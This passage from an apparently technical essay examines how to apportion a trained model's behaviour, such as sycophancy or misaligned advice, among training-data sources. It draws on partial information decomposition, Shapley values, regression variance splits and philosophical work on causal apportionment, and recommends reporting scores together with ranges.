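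Whenever the range closes, at least one source has no unique information. We can never prove from the scores that both sources have unique information, because one end of the range always gives the weaker source zero. We can prove only that the stronger source, A, has at least v(A) − v(B). Whether the weaker source has any unique information depends on the choice of measure, as Van Santen and colleagues point out.

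For given train-alone effects, the range is also widest when the effects are additive. If v(A and B) were 0.70 in the running example, every semivalue would give A 0.40, but A's unique information could be anything from 0.10 to 0.40. So additivity makes the other measures agree but does not help determine the unique part.

This assumes that adding a source never lowers the score. In the sycophancy experiment, training on one half of the preference data raised sycophancy by 23 points, and adding the other half reduced the rise to 20. The formula then gives a width of −3 points, so no split into non-negative parts exists.

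### Agreement between Gaussian measures

A source's contribution might be well defined in cases where rival definitions of unique information agree. The best-known case is the Gaussian result from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, where many measures reduce to the minimum-mutual-information rule. Barrett proved that, when the target is a single number, this rule is the only decomposition with non-negative atoms in which unique information depends only on how each source separately relates to the target.

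Suppose all variables are Gaussian and standardised, and A has a correlation of 0.6 with the target while B has a correlation of 0.4. Multiplying A by two-thirds and adding enough independent noise to keep the same scale gives a new variable, B′, which also has a correlation of 0.4 with the target. B′ is only a noisier version of A, so it has no unique information. Because the variables are Gaussian, the equal correlations mean that B and B′ have the same relation to the target. A measure that depends only on how each variable relates to the target must therefore treat B and B′ the same way and assign B no unique information, however B is actually related to A.

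This makes the rule a poor way to assign credit. Suppose A and B are independent and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the target. Each carries 0.322 bits about the target and together they carry 0.918, so adding B nearly triples the information available from A. Yet the rule assigns no unique information to either source, counting 0.322 bits as redundant and 0.596 as synergy. If A became slightly more accurate, it would get a little unique information and B would still get none.

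The measures agree because they share an assumption, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is right. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) derives Gaussian formulas for a measure that rests on the same assumption but allows negative synergy, so it does not have to follow the rule. In the earlier example, this measure assigns 0.083 bits of unique information to the source with a correlation of 0.4. But it would assign the same amount to B′, and the synergy would then have to be −0.083 bits. Barrett's result also doesn't cover the dependency-constraint measure of James and colleagues, because that measure takes the link between the sources into account.

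Barrett's result also fails when the target consists of several numbers. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) gives an example in which the target is two independent quantities and each source is a noisy measurement of a different one. Each source carries half a bit of information about the target. The minimum-mutual-information rule counts that half bit as redundant, while Kolchinsky's measure gives zero redundancy. A model's scores on a long list of questions form a target with many numbers, so Barrett's result would not generally cover them even if they were Gaussian.

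### Dividing explained variance

Barrett also found that the apparent synergy between independent Gaussian sources comes from the logarithm in mutual information. If we measure how much each source reduces the target's variance, the effects of independent sources add up exactly. In the example with two correlations of 0.6, each source explains 36% of the variance and together they explain 72%. Whether effects add up can therefore depend on the scale used to measure them, as it does for behaviour scores.

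Statisticians face the same problem in regression when they try to divide explained variance between correlated predictors. Suppose predictor A has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and B has a correlation of 0.3. A alone explains 36% of the variance and B alone explains 9%. How much they explain together depends on the correlation between them:

| Correlation between A and B | Explained by both | Added by A | Added by B | Range for A's unique part |
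|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 36% | 9% | 27–36% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 36% | 9% | 27–36% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 57% | 30% | 27–36% |

At a correlation of 0.5, B adds nothing to A and the range narrows to a single value. The rows for correlations of 0 and 0.8 are identical, even though the predictors are uncorrelated in the first case and strongly correlated in the second.

When the correlation between A and B is 0.8, a high value of B on its own predicts a high outcome. In a regression with both predictors, A's coefficient is 1.0 and B's is −0.5, because B helps to correct for errors in A. B explains 9% of the variance alone and also adds 9% to what A explains, but its relationship with the outcome is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Any average of the two figures is also 9%, so even complete agreement between methods doesn't show that B makes a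 single contribution.

### Bricks and mortar

Biologists and philosophers have argued over the same question about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, reprinted from 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to measure who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, we can't say how much of an individual outcome is due to each.

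Geneticists often ask instead how much of the *variation* in a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population.

The same thing happens with random training subsets. In the running example, if A and B each have an inclusion rate of 50%, A accounts for 64% of the variance in the score, B for 29% and their interaction for 7%. If B's inclusion rate rises to 90%, A's share rises to 73%, although no value of v has changed. If B is in every subset, its share is zero, however much of the behaviour it causes. Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, also argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of the strength of causes.

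Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects add up, so that a change in one cause makes the same difference whatever the state of the other. But he warns that researchers who study a narrow range of conditions can greatly underestimate interactions. His warning also applies to datamodels fitted to random halves of the training data. They can accurately predict the behaviour of models trained on new random halves and still fail when a developer removes a whole group of similar examples.

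Lewontin wants researchers to study the *norm of reaction* instead, which is a table of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. The equivalent for training data is the table of v(S).

### Contributing and making a difference

Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) begins with a case in which the causes can be separated. A particle accelerates because of both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, so we can calculate which contributed more. Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed from whether it made a difference. An experiment that removes or changes a cause can show that it made a difference without showing that it contributed a definite share.

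A single step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of terms, one for each example in the batch, so each example's contribution to that change is separate. Over several steps the contributions are no longer separate, because each example's term depends on weights that earlier examples helped to produce.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and sources A and B are identical copies. Training on either one moves the weight halfway from its current value to 1. Training on A moves the weight to 0.50, and training on B then moves it to 0.75. If we measure the change at each step, A contributed 0.50 and B contributed 0.25. But training on only one of them would have left the weight at 0.50, so adding the other made a difference of 0.25, whichever one it was.

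Both accounts are correct. The step-by-step account adds up to 0.75 and uses the actual training order, but it gives A twice as much credit as an identical source just because A came first. It also doesn't predict what would happen if a developer deleted A.

### Can a convention be enough?

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply to philosophers who deny that causation comes in degrees. They argue that people do think about causes in degrees, and that degrees help scientists decide which causes to prioritise. This is a good reason to keep comparing causes, but it doesn't determine which measure to use. Two people can agree that A mattered more than B and still disagree about whether A's share was 60% or 80%.

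In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could divide responsibility for a harm by comparing its causes, and examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another. A court dividing damages needs a rule that the parties can accept as fair, and a rule can be fair even if there was no pre-existing fact about each party's exact share.

The same argument supports using Shapley values for payment. If A and B could each have supplied the part they share, neither owner has a better claim to it, so splitting the payment for that part equally is reasonable. The owners could also agree on the rule and the behaviour score before anyone trains a model, which would make it harder to choose a version that favours one of them.

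This defence works less well for diagnosis. A developer who wants to know what will happen after deleting A needs the leave-out effect, which no agreement between data owners can change. In the running example, the Shapley value assigns 60% of the misaligned behaviour to A. That may be a fair basis for a bill, but it would be misleading to present it as a finding that A caused 60% of the behaviour.

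### Reporting scores and a range

A study can avoid choosing a convention by reporting v(S) for each combination of the sources at issue, together with the range for each source's unique part. In the running example, A's range is 0.10 to 0.20 and B's is 0 to 0.10.

A's unique part is also exactly 0.10 larger than B's, wherever the two values fall in those ranges. Both v(A) and v(B) contain the same redundancy, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so U_A − U_B = v(A) − v(B). The two sources' train-alone effects, leave-out effects and Shapley values also differ by 0.10, as do their values under any other semivalue. With two sources, we can therefore say how much more A contributed than B without choosing between these measures, even when we can't say how much either contributed. This doesn't generally work with three sources, because the difference between A and B can depend on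 whether C is present.

If chance variation in training gave each average score an independent standard error of 0.02, each end of the range for A's unique part would have a standard error of about 0.03. More training runs would shrink those errors, but the range is not a confidence interval and would still run from about 0.10 to 0.20.

Researchers can find a range for one source, A, among a hundred by grouping the other 99 together and using only four training conditions: none of the sources, A only, the other 99 only, and all of them. Van Santen and colleagues show that the two-source limits still apply to groups of sources. They also found that the pairs of groups often can't all have their lowest allowed redundancy at once. This happened in 21% to 100% of the random three- and four-source cases they tried, so it isn't safe to combine the ends of separate ranges into one overall account.

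A report that gives the range should also give the scores. In the bad-advice experiment, a random 5% of the examples had a train-alone effect of at least 40 points but a leave-out effect close to zero. The unique part can't exceed the leave-out effect, so it must be close to zero too. Someone who saw only the unique part might conclude that the examples were harmless.
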